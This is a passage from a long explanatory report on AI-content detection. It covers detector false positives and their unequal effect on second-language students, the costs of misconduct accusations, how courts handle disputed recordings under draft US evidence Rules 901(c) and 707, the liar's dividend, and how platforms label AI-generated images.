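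Newer evidence supports the finding for some detectors but not for all. In *Style as a Confound*, described earlier, detectors based on word predictability did far worse than the best detector on manuscripts by non-native speakers. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites two 2025 studies that found bias against students whose first language isn't English. In contrast, Do cites a 2024 study in which a detector scored all 160 human-written student assignments at zero. But 160 assignments can't rule out a false positive rate of almost 2%, and the rate for a minority can be higher than the overall rate.

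A February 2026 test of Turnitin and Originality.ai included essays by learners of English, so it might have shown more about how often detectors wrongly flag them. AcademicJobs, a recruitment site that summarises the test, reports an overall accuracy of 61% for Turnitin and 69% for Originality.ai on 192 texts, but no separate error rate for the learners' essays. Turnitin's 61% is an accuracy, whereas the older 61% figure is a false positive rate.

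There is therefore good evidence that predictability-based detectors treat second-language writers unfairly, but much less evidence that the leading commercial products do. Washington State's memo adds that some studies found higher false positive rates for neurodivergent students, though it gives no figures. Newby's case is a single example, so it can't show whether autistic students face a higher risk.

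Even a moderate gap in false positive rates would matter. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays by first-language writers and 5% of those by second-language writers, who write a fifth of all honest essays. Among 10,000 honest essays, it would flag 80 by first-language writers and 100 by second-language writers, so the second group would receive 56% of the false flags. If 10% of the essays in each group involved AI and the detector caught 90% of those, a flagged essay would have a 91% chance of involving AI if it came from a first-language writer, but only a 67% chance if it came from a second-language writer. An instructor who treated the two flags alike would apply a lower standard of proof to the second-language writer.

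### What an accusation costs

Much of the harm can happen before anyone reaches a decision. Madeleine, a nursing student at Australian Catholic University, was applying for graduate jobs when the university accused her of using AI. Her transcript read "results withheld" during the six months it took to clear her, and she believes this is partly why she didn't get a graduate position. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* summarises reports of withheld grades, failed subjects and damaged graduation prospects elsewhere in Australia. A suspension can also threaten an international student's visa if it depends on enrolment, though none of these reports documents a lost visa.

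Curtis and White (2026), in *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*, surveyed 22 students at two Australian universities who had faced a formal investigation. More than half recalled extremely severe anxiety at the time, and half recalled severe symptoms of depression. Only three scored in the normal range for depression, anxiety and stress. The sample is tiny, the students were describing past feelings, and the allegations covered all kinds of misconduct. Some students had presumably broken the rules. Still, they reported far more distress than the general population does, and students said that long procedures made it worse.

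In the earlier table of decision thresholds, asking a student informally about a flag required only a 25% probability of AI use, because questioning a student who hadn't used AI did little harm. A formal investigation that withholds a student's results for six months is itself a penalty, so it should have a much higher threshold. Universities can lower that threshold by releasing results while they investigate.

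Writers lose income, and they may also change how they write. McGraw now avoids certain words and the em dash, and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping that inconsistency will look human. The Authors Guild has heard from other authors who changed their style to avoid sounding like AI. Students may face the same pressure. A tutor told UMSU, the University of Melbourne's student union, that careful writers try to avoid the small inconsistencies that detectors treat as signs of a human author.

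### Why a second detector rarely clears anyone

Many accused people do what Newby's parents did and look for a detector that gives the opposite result. This helps less if the second detector often misses AI text. The Authors Guild ran ten of its own articles, all from 2022 or earlier, through five detectors. Pangram and Originality.ai scored every article at 1% or lower, and Grammarly's highest score was 9%. ZeroGPT's scores ranged from 5% to 76%, and Sidekicker.ai's from 71% to 100%.

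The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* points out that these results are little evidence of how well the better tools catch AI text. A detector that scored everything zero would have had a perfect result. The test therefore can't show how much weight Newby's two zeros deserved. ZeroGPT's zero is especially hard to interpret, since the tool didn't give 0% to any of the ten human-written articles.

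An accused student can also try several detectors and show the instructor only the favourable result. Epoch AI notes that companies can update their detectors without notice, so a later check may use a different version from the one that flagged the work.

The table starts from the instructor's 91% and shows how different findings in the student's favour would change it. All the percentages are invented, and the calculations assume that each finding is independent of the original flag, both among AI users and among honest students.

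| Finding in the student's favour | Chance if the student used AI | Chance if the student is honest | Likelihood ratio | Probability of AI use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One good detector, chosen in advance, doesn't flag the essay | 10% | 99% | 0.10 | 50% |
| One poor detector, chosen in advance, doesn't flag it | 60% | 99% | 0.61 | 86% |
| At least one of five poor detectors doesn't flag it | 99% | 100% | 0.99 | 91% |
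| The version history shows gradual writing | 10% | 80% | 0.13 | 56% |
| The same, when faking a history is common | 50% | 80% | 0.63 | 86% |
| The student explains the essay well | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 69% |

A second detector can be useful if it rarely misses AI text and somebody chooses it before seeing its result. The court rightly held that Adelphi should have considered Newby's two results, but Adelphi could reasonably have given them little weight.

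### Drafts, version histories and questions

Evidence about how someone wrote a text can correct mistakes that detectors share. A plain style that triggers one detector may trigger another, but it doesn't affect whether the student has drafts. Some word processors also save a version history, which shows when each passage appeared and how it changed. A history in which an essay grows over several evenings, with false starts and deleted paragraphs, is more likely if the student wrote the essay than if a chatbot did.

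That advantage shrinks as faking gets easier. Constantin (2026), in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point*, reports on "autotypers", programs that enter a finished text as if somebody were typing it. Even a genuine typing record doesn't rule out a student copying from a chatbot on another screen. Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* describes a Turnitin tool in which students write their assignments so that markers can see the timeline. It may make faking harder, but it also monitors every honest student.

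A missing history needs more caution. In the table, 80% of honest students and 10% of AI users can show one, so 20% of honest students and 90% of AI users can't. Its absence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favour of AI use. If nobody told the students to keep drafts, and only 40% of the honest ones have a history, the ratio falls to 90 to 60, or 1.5. Instructors who want to rely on drafts should say so when they set the assignment.

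Oral questions test whether a student understands the essay. They work best soon after the student hands it in, but students at Australian Catholic University told the ABC that they heard of the allegations only at the end of the semester. Honest students may also do badly because they are anxious or speaking a second language. A student who carefully studied a chatbot's essay may do well, so good answers don't establish who wrote it.

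These checks are most useful together. If the version history and the oral explanation are independent, the two favourable findings lower the probability of AI use from 91% to 22%. Singapore's Ministry of Education (2026) describes a similar approach in its September guidance, in which educators talk to the student and, if necessary, ask for drafts or earlier work. Earlier work is most useful for comparison if the student wrote it under supervision, for the reasons given in the previous section.

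### The case for screening

Detector makers can fairly object that critics often treat all detectors as equally bad. Pangram claims that the new generation of tools is more than 99.9% accurate, and the independent tests described earlier support a very low false positive rate for its detector on longer texts. In a test of 81 essays covered by Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026), Turnitin flagged none of the essays that people had written alone. But it tended to overstate small amounts of AI text and understate large ones, so a student who used AI for a few permitted sentences could appear to have used it much more.

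Undetected cheating also does harm. A HEPI survey that Do cites found that 12% of British undergraduates put AI-generated text directly into their assessed work in 2026, up from 3% in 2024. The share of essays could be lower than the share of students, but the figure suggests that a base rate of 1% is too low for many courses. Research for England's higher education regulator, based on the views of 244 staff and 91 students, concluded that students can use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with little engagement of their own. When they do, honest classmates compete against work done largely by AI. In subjects like nursing, graduates may lack skills that their patients depend on.

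Editors struggle instead with the volume of submissions. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 a month in 2021. By February 2023 that number had doubled, and its editor, Neil Clarke, had to stop accepting submissions for a time. Clarke told NPR that he doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors, but thinks some could help overwhelmed editors if they check the findings. He wants editors who suspect a manuscript is AI-generated to respond with "rejection, not an accusation".

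A wrongful quiet rejection does less harm than a misconduct finding, because it protects the writer's reputation and magazines turn down most submissions anyway. But the writer doesn't learn that a detector was involved and can't dispute the result. If many magazines use the same detector, a writer whose style triggers it could be rejected by all of them without finding out why. The Authors Guild asks publishers to disclose their methods and let authors respond, and argues that cancelling a contract because of a detector result alone would be a breach of contract.

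### What universities have changed

Many universities now either don't use detectors or forbid staff to rely on them alone. Washington State's memo lists six other American research universities that have banned Turnitin's detector from misconduct cases, including Berkeley and Michigan State. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) quotes similar positions from Yale and Cornell, and AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) describes the same trend, even as cheating gets easier. In Canada, Waterloo switched off Turnitin's detector in September 2025, and Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026), from a working group, advises against using any detector in misconduct cases.

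Singapore's Nanyang Technological University will stop using its detector in 2027, according to CNA's *NTU to stop using 'fundamentally unreliable' AI detector from 2027* (2026). Singapore Management University is keeping its detectors as "one input among several". *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (Mashabane, 2026) describes a similar divide among South African universities. The University of Southern Mississippi also keeps Turnitin's detector, but tells staff that its output can't be the only evidence and is unreliable for texts shorter than 300 words or longer than 30,000.

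A rule against relying on a detector alone is only useful if staff follow it before they accuse anyone. At Washington State, a third of the AI cases that reached a hearing board between 2023 and 2025 ended in "not responsible" because the accuser had no evidence besides a detector. The boards applied the right standard, but those students still had to go through a hearing. Melbourne's official policy also says that Turnitin alone can't prove misconduct, but interviews by UMSU suggest that practice differs.

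Switching off the detector doesn't end false accusations, because instructors can still suspect students from their own reading. Washington State's memo notes that even people experienced with AI can have a false positive rate of 4% or more when they judge whether AI wrote a text. At 4%, they would wrongly suspect 40 of every 1,000 honest essays, four times as many as a detector with a 1% rate. The university therefore also treats an instructor's suspicion as insufficient for a finding, and asks instructors to redesign their courses so that some assessed work is secure against AI.

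## How courts handle disputed recordings and detector results

Suppose an employee sues for unfair dismissal and offers a voicemail in which her manager threatens to fire her for reporting a safety problem. The company says she made it with a voice-cloning program. In an American jury trial, the judge decides whether the jurors may hear the voicemail (its admissibility), and the jurors then decide how much to believe it (its weight).

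### A low bar for recordings and a higher one for experts

In US federal courts, Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence to support a finding that an item is what the party offering it claims. If a party offers a voicemail that it says a company's manager left, the voicemail meets this requirement as long as reasonable jurors could believe it is genuine, even if the judge doesn't. Testimony from a colleague who recognises the manager's voice is usually enough. The company can then tell the jury why it thinks the voicemail is fake.

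Expert testimony has to meet a higher standard. Under Rule 702, the judge must find it more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods, reliably applied. If the company calls an audio examiner who used an AI detector, the judge has to consider whether the detector is reliable. A cloned voicemail can therefore reach the jury more easily than a detector result that would show it is fake. This difference in standards was reasonable when making a convincing forgery took skill and money.

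### What the standards mean as probabilities

| Standard | Who applies it | Rough probability |
|---|---|---|
| Enough evidence to support a finding | Judge, on authenticity | No fixed figure, but a reasonable juror could go above 50% |
| More likely than not | Judge, on expert testimony; jury, in most civil cases | Above 50% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Jury, in criminal cases | Often put at 90% or more |

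Suppose reasonable jurors who heard the colleague's testimony could put the chance that the voicemail is genuine anywhere from 20% to 70%, and the judge puts it at 35%. Rule 901(a) allows the voicemail into evidence because some reasonable jurors would put the chance above 50%. If the judge personally had to find it more likely genuine than not, the jury would not hear it.

Judges disagree about what probability "beyond a reasonable doubt" requires in criminal trials. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), the federal judge Jack Weinstein asked colleagues for a figure, and their answers ranged from 76% to 95%.

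Some scholars reject translating standards of proof into probabilities. A civil plaintiff usually has to prove each element of a claim separately. If two independent elements are each 60% probable, the plaintiff has proved both, yet the chance that both are true is only 36%. Ronald Allen, a law professor at Northwestern University, argues that jurors don't multiply probabilities at all, but compare the two sides' explanations and accept the more plausible one. The rodeo case described earlier also raises doubt about whether a probability alone can ever justify a verdict. These objections matter less for authenticity, which is a single question of fact. A judge who has to find a voicemail "more likely than not" genuine is in practice deciding whether the probability that it is genuine is above one half.

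### Draft Rule 901(c)

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which proposes changes to the federal rules, has spent three years on AI. One worry is that a witness can honestly vouch for a recording that is fake. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out the committee's working draft of a new Rule 901(c), which would work as follows in the voicemail case:

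1. The company must present evidence from which a reasonable person could find that generative AI fabricated all or part of the voicemail. It normally has to give notice before the trial.
2. If the company does so, the employee must persuade the judge that the voicemail is more likely than not authentic. Otherwise the jury won't hear it.

If the company's evidence is too weak, the ordinary low standard still applies. Even if the employee persuades the judge, the company can still challenge the voicemail before the jury, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*.

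Once an inquiry begins, the employee needs much better evidence than before. According to the committee's draft note, testimony from a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough, because the witness may have been fooled. That is true of the colleague who recognises the manager's voice, since even the professional examiner in the Czech experiment accepted cloned voices. But it is too sweeping for someone who filmed an event and still has the phone. Such a witness may lie, but a deepfake can hardly have fooled them about what they saw. A judge who believes them should put the chance that the video is authentic well above 50%.

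The draft also makes no exception for criminal defendants. Suppose a man accused of robbery offers a video that shows him in another town at the time. The prosecution presents enough evidence of fabrication to start an inquiry, and the judge finds a 40% chance that the video is authentic. The draft would keep the video from the jury, even though a 40% chance that the man was in another town is a reasonable doubt by every figure that Weinstein's colleagues gave.

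### Whether a detector score should be enough to start an inquiry

The draft doesn't specify what kind of evidence the challenger needs. Suppose the company's only evidence is a detector flag, and the detector works as well on recordings like this one as the instructor's did on essays. The probability that the voicemail is fake is then 91% if 1 in 10 such voicemails is fake, but only 48% if 1 in 100 is.

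Nobody knows which base rate is more accurate. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed federal judges, and 931 (45%) replied. According to Brinsa, 15 said that a litigant in their court had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, and most of the 15 had seen this once. The survey counted challenges, so it includes genuine recordings that someone called fake and leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. One judge reported a Texas case in which a person was indicted because an informant had given the government fabricated audiovisual material, though nobody has established that AI produced it. The survey also leaves out state courts, which hear most family disputes, and a Virginia judge has called such disputes a hotbed for fabricated images.

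Since the company only has to show that a reasonable person *could* find fabrication, a judge might accept any base rate that isn't absurd. A flag from a well-tested detector would then often be enough. But a challenger can keep testing until a detector flags something. If the company runs a genuine voicemail through five detectors that each wrongly flag 5% of genuine recordings, and their errors are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one will flag it. Checking many genuine recordings with one detector also makes a false flag likely. Each false flag could force the other side to hire an expert or lose the recording.

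A detector score should be enough by itself only if the party challenging the recording can show the detector's error rates on comparable recordings and discloses every detector it tried. A printout that reads "86% fake" is not enough, because it includes neither the error rates nor a list of the detectors tried.

Daniel Capra, the Fordham law professor who drafts rules for the committee, has proposed a list of facts that could support a challenge, and a detector score isn't among them. Brinsa gives the eight items:

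- metadata that is absent or looks wrong
- timestamps that don't agree with each other
- edits or traces of compression that nobody can explain
- a copy offered without the original file
- periods when nobody can say who held the file, so that someone could have altered it
- flaws in the sound, or sound that doesn't match the picture
- a proponent who is known to use generative AI
- other evidence that conflicts with the item

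Some of these facts are much stronger evidence than others. A phone company log showing no call from the manager that day would be strong evidence that the voicemail is fake. The employee's use of a chatbot would be almost no evidence of that, because many honest people use chatbots.

Several items on the list can also share an innocent cause. If the employee's sister forwarded her the voicemail through a messaging app, the app may have removed the metadata, changed the timestamp and compressed the sound, and the employee may never have had the original file. A judge who counted these as four separate reasons for suspicion would make the same mistake as someone who multiplies the ratios of two overlapping detectors. Asking the sister for her copy would be more useful than counting the anomalies.

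### Draft Rule 707 and detector results as evidence

When judges decide whether to admit an item, they aren't bound by most of the rules of evidence, so a judge could consider a detector score even if the jury never hears it. If the company wants the jury to hear the score, the score must be admissible too. Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on a detector, but it doesn't clearly cover a paralegal who uploaded the voicemail to a website and reads out the result.

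Draft Rule 707 would close this gap. It concerns evidence that a party openly presents as the product of AI, such as a detector score or a facial recognition match, whereas Rule 901(c) concerns items that are secretly AI-made. If an AI result would count as expert testimony coming from a person, its proponent would have to meet the same four requirements as under Rule 702. The committee published an earlier version in August 2025 and revised it in May 2026. The revision made three main changes:

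- The proponent ordinarily has to provide an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the result. Only in exceptional circumstances may the judge accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.
- The proponent has to give the other side reasonable notice.
- The rule covers "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence, a term that most commenters thought too broad.

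Under the draft note, a judge should usually consider whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, and whether someone independent of the developer has validated the system in similar circumstances. The judge should also consider whether others can reproduce the result and whether the opponent knows enough about how the system works. A detector company that had tested its product only on studio speech would struggle with the first two points if the disputed recording were a compressed voicemail.

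According to the note, a judge should usually exclude the output of a system that nobody can explain, unless an expert can explain how developers trained it and show that its error rate is low. That exception matters for detectors, since most are neural networks whose scores are hard to explain. But the note's phrase "a low rate of error" doesn't separate false positives from misses. If a detector flags 1% of genuine recordings and 6% of fakes, its false positive rate is low, but it misses 94% of fakes, so a "no AI detected" result is almost no evidence that a recording is genuine. A judge who applied the rule would therefore have to ask for both rates.

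Opinions on the draft differ widely. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) counts more than 70 written comments on the August 2025 version. The Justice Department wrote that the rule "is likely to create problems where few problems currently exist", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI output without an expert, especially in criminal cases.

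Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks the existing rules mostly suffice but agrees about the gap. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives his example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. No rule squarely forbids that testimony. Bellin would apply the rule against hearsay, which generally keeps out statements made outside the courtroom. The committee considers that rule a poor fit because its remedy is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine software.

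Even Rule 707 would leave some of that problem unsolved. A party could use an expert to persuade the judge before the trial, then present the score to the jury without one. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asks whether the other side could meaningfully test such evidence at trial. Under the draft note, the opponent can introduce its own expert or contrary data, and the judge should consider warning jurors that AI output can be wrong. The warning costs little, but being allowed to call an expert is little help to an employee who can't afford one.

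In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), a judge asked similar questions without Rule 707. Joshua Puloka, on trial in a Washington state court for a triple murder outside a bar, offered a bystander's phone video that a video editor had sharpened with AI software. Washington courts admit a new scientific method only if the relevant experts generally accept it, and Judge Leroy McCullough found that forensic video analysts didn't accept this one. The enhanced video had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, and the editor, who had no forensic training, didn't know what videos the software had learned from. The judge excluded the enhanced video because he concluded that it showed what the software "thinks" should be there.

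The pixels added to the enhanced video were guesses that looked like a recording, and no one could tell the jury how often such guesses are wrong. None of this implied that the defence had faked anything. Since the original video was still available, excluding the enhanced one deprived the defence of relatively little reliable evidence.

### What the committee decided in 2026

On 7 May 2026 the committee chose not to recommend action on Rule 707. It also decided that an amendment on deepfakes wasn't warranted for now, since few courts had faced the problem and only 15 judges in the survey had reported a challenge. It kept working on Rule 901(c) so that a draft would be ready if the problem grew, and it planned to present both drafts to technology experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that Rule 707 could not take effect for more than three years.

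The experts spoke in Boston on 15 October. According to Brinsa, Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the committee that she doesn't expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist in the future, and that there is no universal way to verify content because each company runs its own watermarking system. Devin Norder of Meta said that people can't distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media. Both have worked on C2PA or watermarking, so they know the subject well but also have a professional interest in provenance records as the alternative to detection. The tests described earlier show how quickly a detector can fail on a new generator, but they don't support a claim that detection is already hopeless.

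Coverage of the meeting reports no formal decision on either rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the rulemaking is stuck and that lawyers and judges are protesting. Both rules therefore remain drafts, and federal judges still decide these disputes under Rules 901(a) and 702.

Waiting causes harm that the committee's survey can't measure, since nobody challenges a fake that fools everyone. But a rule adopted now could last for decades, and the committee would have to set the rule's burdens of proof without knowing how common fakes are.

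### The liar's dividend

As people learn more about deepfakes, dishonest people can more easily dismiss genuine recordings as fake. This advantage is called the liar's dividend.

In *Huang v. Tesla*, Tesla wouldn't confirm that recordings of its chief executive, Elon Musk, were genuine. The case concerned Walter Huang, who died in 2018 when his Tesla crashed with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. His family's lawyers wanted to question Musk about recorded statements, including one from a 2016 interview on stage that Tesla's cars could already drive more safely than a person. Tesla argued that Musk, like many public figures, is the subject of many deepfakes. In 2023 Judge Evette Pennypacker of the California Superior Court called this argument "deeply troubling" because it would let famous people disown anything they had said in public. In a tentative ruling, she ordered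 Musk to answer questions under oath about whether he had made the statements.

Tesla made a general argument about recordings of famous people but gave no reason to doubt this interview, which an audience had watched. Asking Musk was also a good way to get new evidence, since a person can usually say whether he gave an interview and would risk a perjury charge by lying.

An unsupported denial that a recording is genuine is weak evidence of fabrication, even when the denial is sincere. Suppose 95% of people shown a fake recording call it fake, and 30% of those shown a genuine one also call it fake. The denial then has a likelihood ratio of about 3, which raises a 1% probability of fabrication to about 3%. If denials become routine and 90% of people call genuine recordings fake, the ratio falls to about 1.1 and a denial barely changes the probability.

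Draft Rule 901(c) limits the liar's dividend mainly by requiring more than a denial before a court will inquire into whether an item is fake. Its notice requirement also makes it harder to surprise the other side with a deepfake claim at trial. But the rule covers only challenges to particular items, so a lawyer could still try to persuade jurors that no recording can be trusted. The draft note relies on judges' existing powers to deal with that tactic.

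Rule 403 lets judges exclude evidence that would confuse or mislead the jury. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the decision to exclude a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defence hadn't connected it to the messages in the case. Judges can also stop lawyers from making baseless claims. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told jurors, without evidence, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The defence won, but the court reversed the judgment.

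Courts have to use these powers with some care. Forgery is now cheap, and this is relevant because it affects the base rate of forged recordings. A juror who thinks a cloned voice would cost thousands of dollars will trust the voicemail too much. But the low cost of forgery becomes misleading when a lawyer presents it as evidence about the particular voicemail in dispute.

The first requirement of Rule 901(c) could also fail to serve its purpose if judges let a single detector flag start an inquiry. A party lying to suppress a genuine recording would then only have to find one detector that flags it.

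### How well people recognise fakes

Judges and jurors often start by looking at and listening to the recording themselves. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California housing dispute, plaintiffs without a lawyer submitted a video of a supposed witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the woman's voice was monotonous and disjointed, her face was fuzzy and showed no emotion, and she twitched and repeated her expressions every few seconds. The judge concluded that the video was a deepfake and dismissed the lawsuit. The plaintiffs asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had suspected AI use but not proved it, and she refused.

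A bad connection could explain both a fuzzy face and broken speech, so together these cues are weaker evidence than they seem. Expressions that repeat in a loop are much harder to explain in a genuine recording. The judge needed to be very sure before dismissing the case, because dismissal is among the most severe penalties a civil court can impose. The fake was crude enough to make that certainty possible.

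*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested people on better fakes. The researchers collected 200 authentic photographs of the kind people submit in small disputes, 20 in each of ten categories such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts, and left out anything that looked professionally staged. OpenAI's GPT-4o described each photograph, and six image generators each made a picture from every description, producing 1,200 synthetic images. The researchers showed images from this collection to 136 lay people and four general-purpose AI models.

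The lay people were right 64.8% of the time. On pictures from the two strongest generators, they did no better than guessing, with accuracy of 48.5% for Gemini-3-Pro-Image and 51.0% for Flux-2-Max. The AI models never labeled an authentic photograph synthetic, but on average they detected only 5.9% of the pictures from Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

Zero false positives on 200 photographs can't rule out a false positive rate of 1.5%, as with the 200 human-written texts described earlier. For a picture that may have come from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the test therefore supports a likelihood ratio of only about 4 for a flag. The absence of a flag has a ratio of about 0.94, so a court would be badly mistaken to treat it as proof of authenticity.

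The four models also tended to make the same mistakes, while people's mistakes were largely unrelated to the models'. A person and a model are therefore a better pair than two models, though neither helps much on the hardest images. The models tested are about a year old. Newer ones may do better, but they will also be used on images from newer generators.

Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and texts as authentic or AI-generated. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) reports that participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance. They were at chance for images and audio and below it for video and text. They were too ready to accept synthetic images and audio as real and to dismiss genuine video and text as fake.

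Legal training made no difference. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, and participants were most confident about the kind of material they judged least accurately. One juror's certainty that the voicemail "sounds real" is therefore little reason for the others to agree.

The worse-than-chance result is uncertain because the study had many participants but only 28 items. A few odd-looking genuine videos could have pulled the score for video below 50%, and a different 28 items might have put it slightly above. The more robust finding is that people's unaided impressions were nearly useless on this material, for lawyers as well as for everyone else.

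Neither study measures how often trials reach the right answer. Jurors in the voicemail case would also hear from the employee, the manager and perhaps the phone company, and would learn where the file had been. The studies suggest that jurors should rely mostly on that evidence, and that cross-examining a witness about how a recording looks or sounds won't reveal much.

Wang, Cerrone and Sevier conclude that the two draft rules don't go far enough. They want the proponent to have to prove authenticity as soon as the opponent identifies a "specific, articulable basis" for believing that AI generated or materially altered an item. This standard is easier to meet than the draft's, since a suspicious gap in the metadata might satisfy it without being enough to support a finding that the item is fake. It would catch more forgeries but also let more people cast doubt on genuine recordings. They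 also want courts to use technical screening and provenance checks routinely, without letting any single tool decide whether an item is authentic.

### Canada's more flexible approach

In October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council, which issues guidance to federally appointed judges, released updated guidelines on AI and digital evidence. The guidelines aren't binding and create no new test. As Lee (2026) explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, they apply existing principles to two risks, that a court accepts a fake as genuine and that someone dismisses genuine evidence as fake. Under the guidelines, judges should decide a claim of fabrication from the rest of the evidence, without accepting it just because the technology to fake evidence exists or dismissing it without consideration.

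In the Ontario case *R. v. Medow* (2025), one of the guidelines' examples, the judge agreed that deepfakes exist and are getting better, but wouldn't accept, without evidence, that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. Draft Rule 901(c) would give the same result because the defence had no evidence of fabrication.

The two approaches would differ more in a closer case. Under the American draft, the employee only has to meet the usual minimum until the company's evidence reaches a set level. She then has to prove the voicemail is authentic, or the court excludes it. A Canadian judge can respond to a modest doubt by giving a recording less weight instead of excluding it. That suits evidence of middling strength and avoids the problem of the robbery defendant whose video is 40% likely to be authentic. But it makes the outcome harder to predict, so a party can't easily tell whether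 it needs to pay for an expert.

Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the province's Civil Rules Committee is drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes in civil cases, and that it expected to have a text in November 2026.

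## How platforms turn provenance signals into labels and removals

A judge can spend days on one recording, but a large social media platform receives millions of images and videos a day and has to handle nearly all of them automatically. Based on whatever signals it finds, the platform may label an item, rank it lower in the feed or remove it, but very often it takes no action.

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street, erases a road sign with an AI tool and posts the result. The flood is real and AI changed only a small part of the picture, so the right label isn't obvious.

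### From upload to label

The platform can first look at the file's metadata. The photographer's editing program may have added a signed C2PA record or an unsigned entry in the Digital Source Type field, either of which can indicate that AI was involved. But the metadata may be lost on the way to the platform. Indicator, a news site that investigates online deception, found in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* that whether an image got a label depended partly on the device used to upload it.

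Metadata that survives helps only if the platform checks for that type of metadata. Meta's image generator used the Digital Source Type field and apparently didn't add Content Credentials. IPTC, the press standards body behind the field, reports that Instagram recognised some of these images as AI-generated but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that some platforms use C2PA data only internally, without showing it to users.

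The platform can also test for a hidden watermark if it has the matching detector. If it finds no mark, it can run an AI detector or rely on the uploader to disclose AI use. TikTok requires people to label realistic AI-generated scenes, but The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* notes that creators forget such rules, misunderstand them or ignore them to get more views. For this reason, YouTube now adds labels even when the creator hasn't disclosed AI use.

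An uploader's declaration that an image is AI-generated is much stronger evidence than the lack of one. If 30% of people who post AI images declare them, and 1 in 1,000 other people ticks the box by mistake, a declaration has a likelihood ratio of 300, which means it multiplies the odds that the image is AI-generated by 300. An unticked box has a ratio of about 0.7, so it lowers those odds by only about 30%.

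In *Labeling AI-Generated Images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2024), Meta said it would read metadata and invisible marks from other companies' generators, require users to declare realistic AI video and audio, and develop classifiers for content without marks. The announcement gave no cut-off or error rate for those classifiers. Without error rates, nobody outside the company can work out how strong a label is as evidence.

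### Meta's "Made with AI" label

In May 2024 Meta began labeling images "Made with AI" if they carried these industry signals. Some editing programs added the same signals after minor retouching, and photographers soon found the label on real photographs. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found it on an old picture of a basketball game and suspected Adobe's cropping tool was responsible.

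When someone had retouched a picture with an AI tool, the metadata correctly recorded that AI had been used, but the "Made with AI" label was misleading because many viewers took it to mean that AI had generated the picture.

Meta changed the wording of its AI label to "AI info" in July 2024. In September it moved the label into the post's menu for content that AI had only edited, but kept it visible on AI-generated content. It also said it would show whether a label came from an industry signal or from the uploader.

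This treats the flood photographer more fairly, but how much AI changed a photograph is a poor guide to how deceptive the change is. Someone who used AI to add floodwater to a photograph of a dry street would also have only edited it, so the label would be just as hard to find.

### How often platforms label AI content

In October 2025 Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the highest share, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own in-app tool but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the findings.

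Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The last two columns of the table show how informative a missing label would be if 10% of uploads were AI-made and the platforms never labelled human-made ones.

| Platform | AI items labelled, March 2026 | Likelihood ratio of a missing label | Probability of AI afterwards |
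|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, Pinterest | 67% | 0.33 | 4% |
| YouTube | about 50% | 0.5 | 5% |
| TikTok | about 33% | 0.67 | 7% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 0.86 | 9% |

On Instagram, then, the lack of a label is very weak evidence that an item was not AI-generated. The other rows are probably too favourable to the platforms, because all the test items came from three large companies that have promised to mark their output.

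The averages also depend on the mix of tools tested. IPTC reported that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models in March, so all their misses were items from Google's or Meta's tools. A missing label on one of these platforms was therefore strong evidence that an image had not come unedited from OpenAI, but weak evidence that it had not come unedited from Google or Meta.

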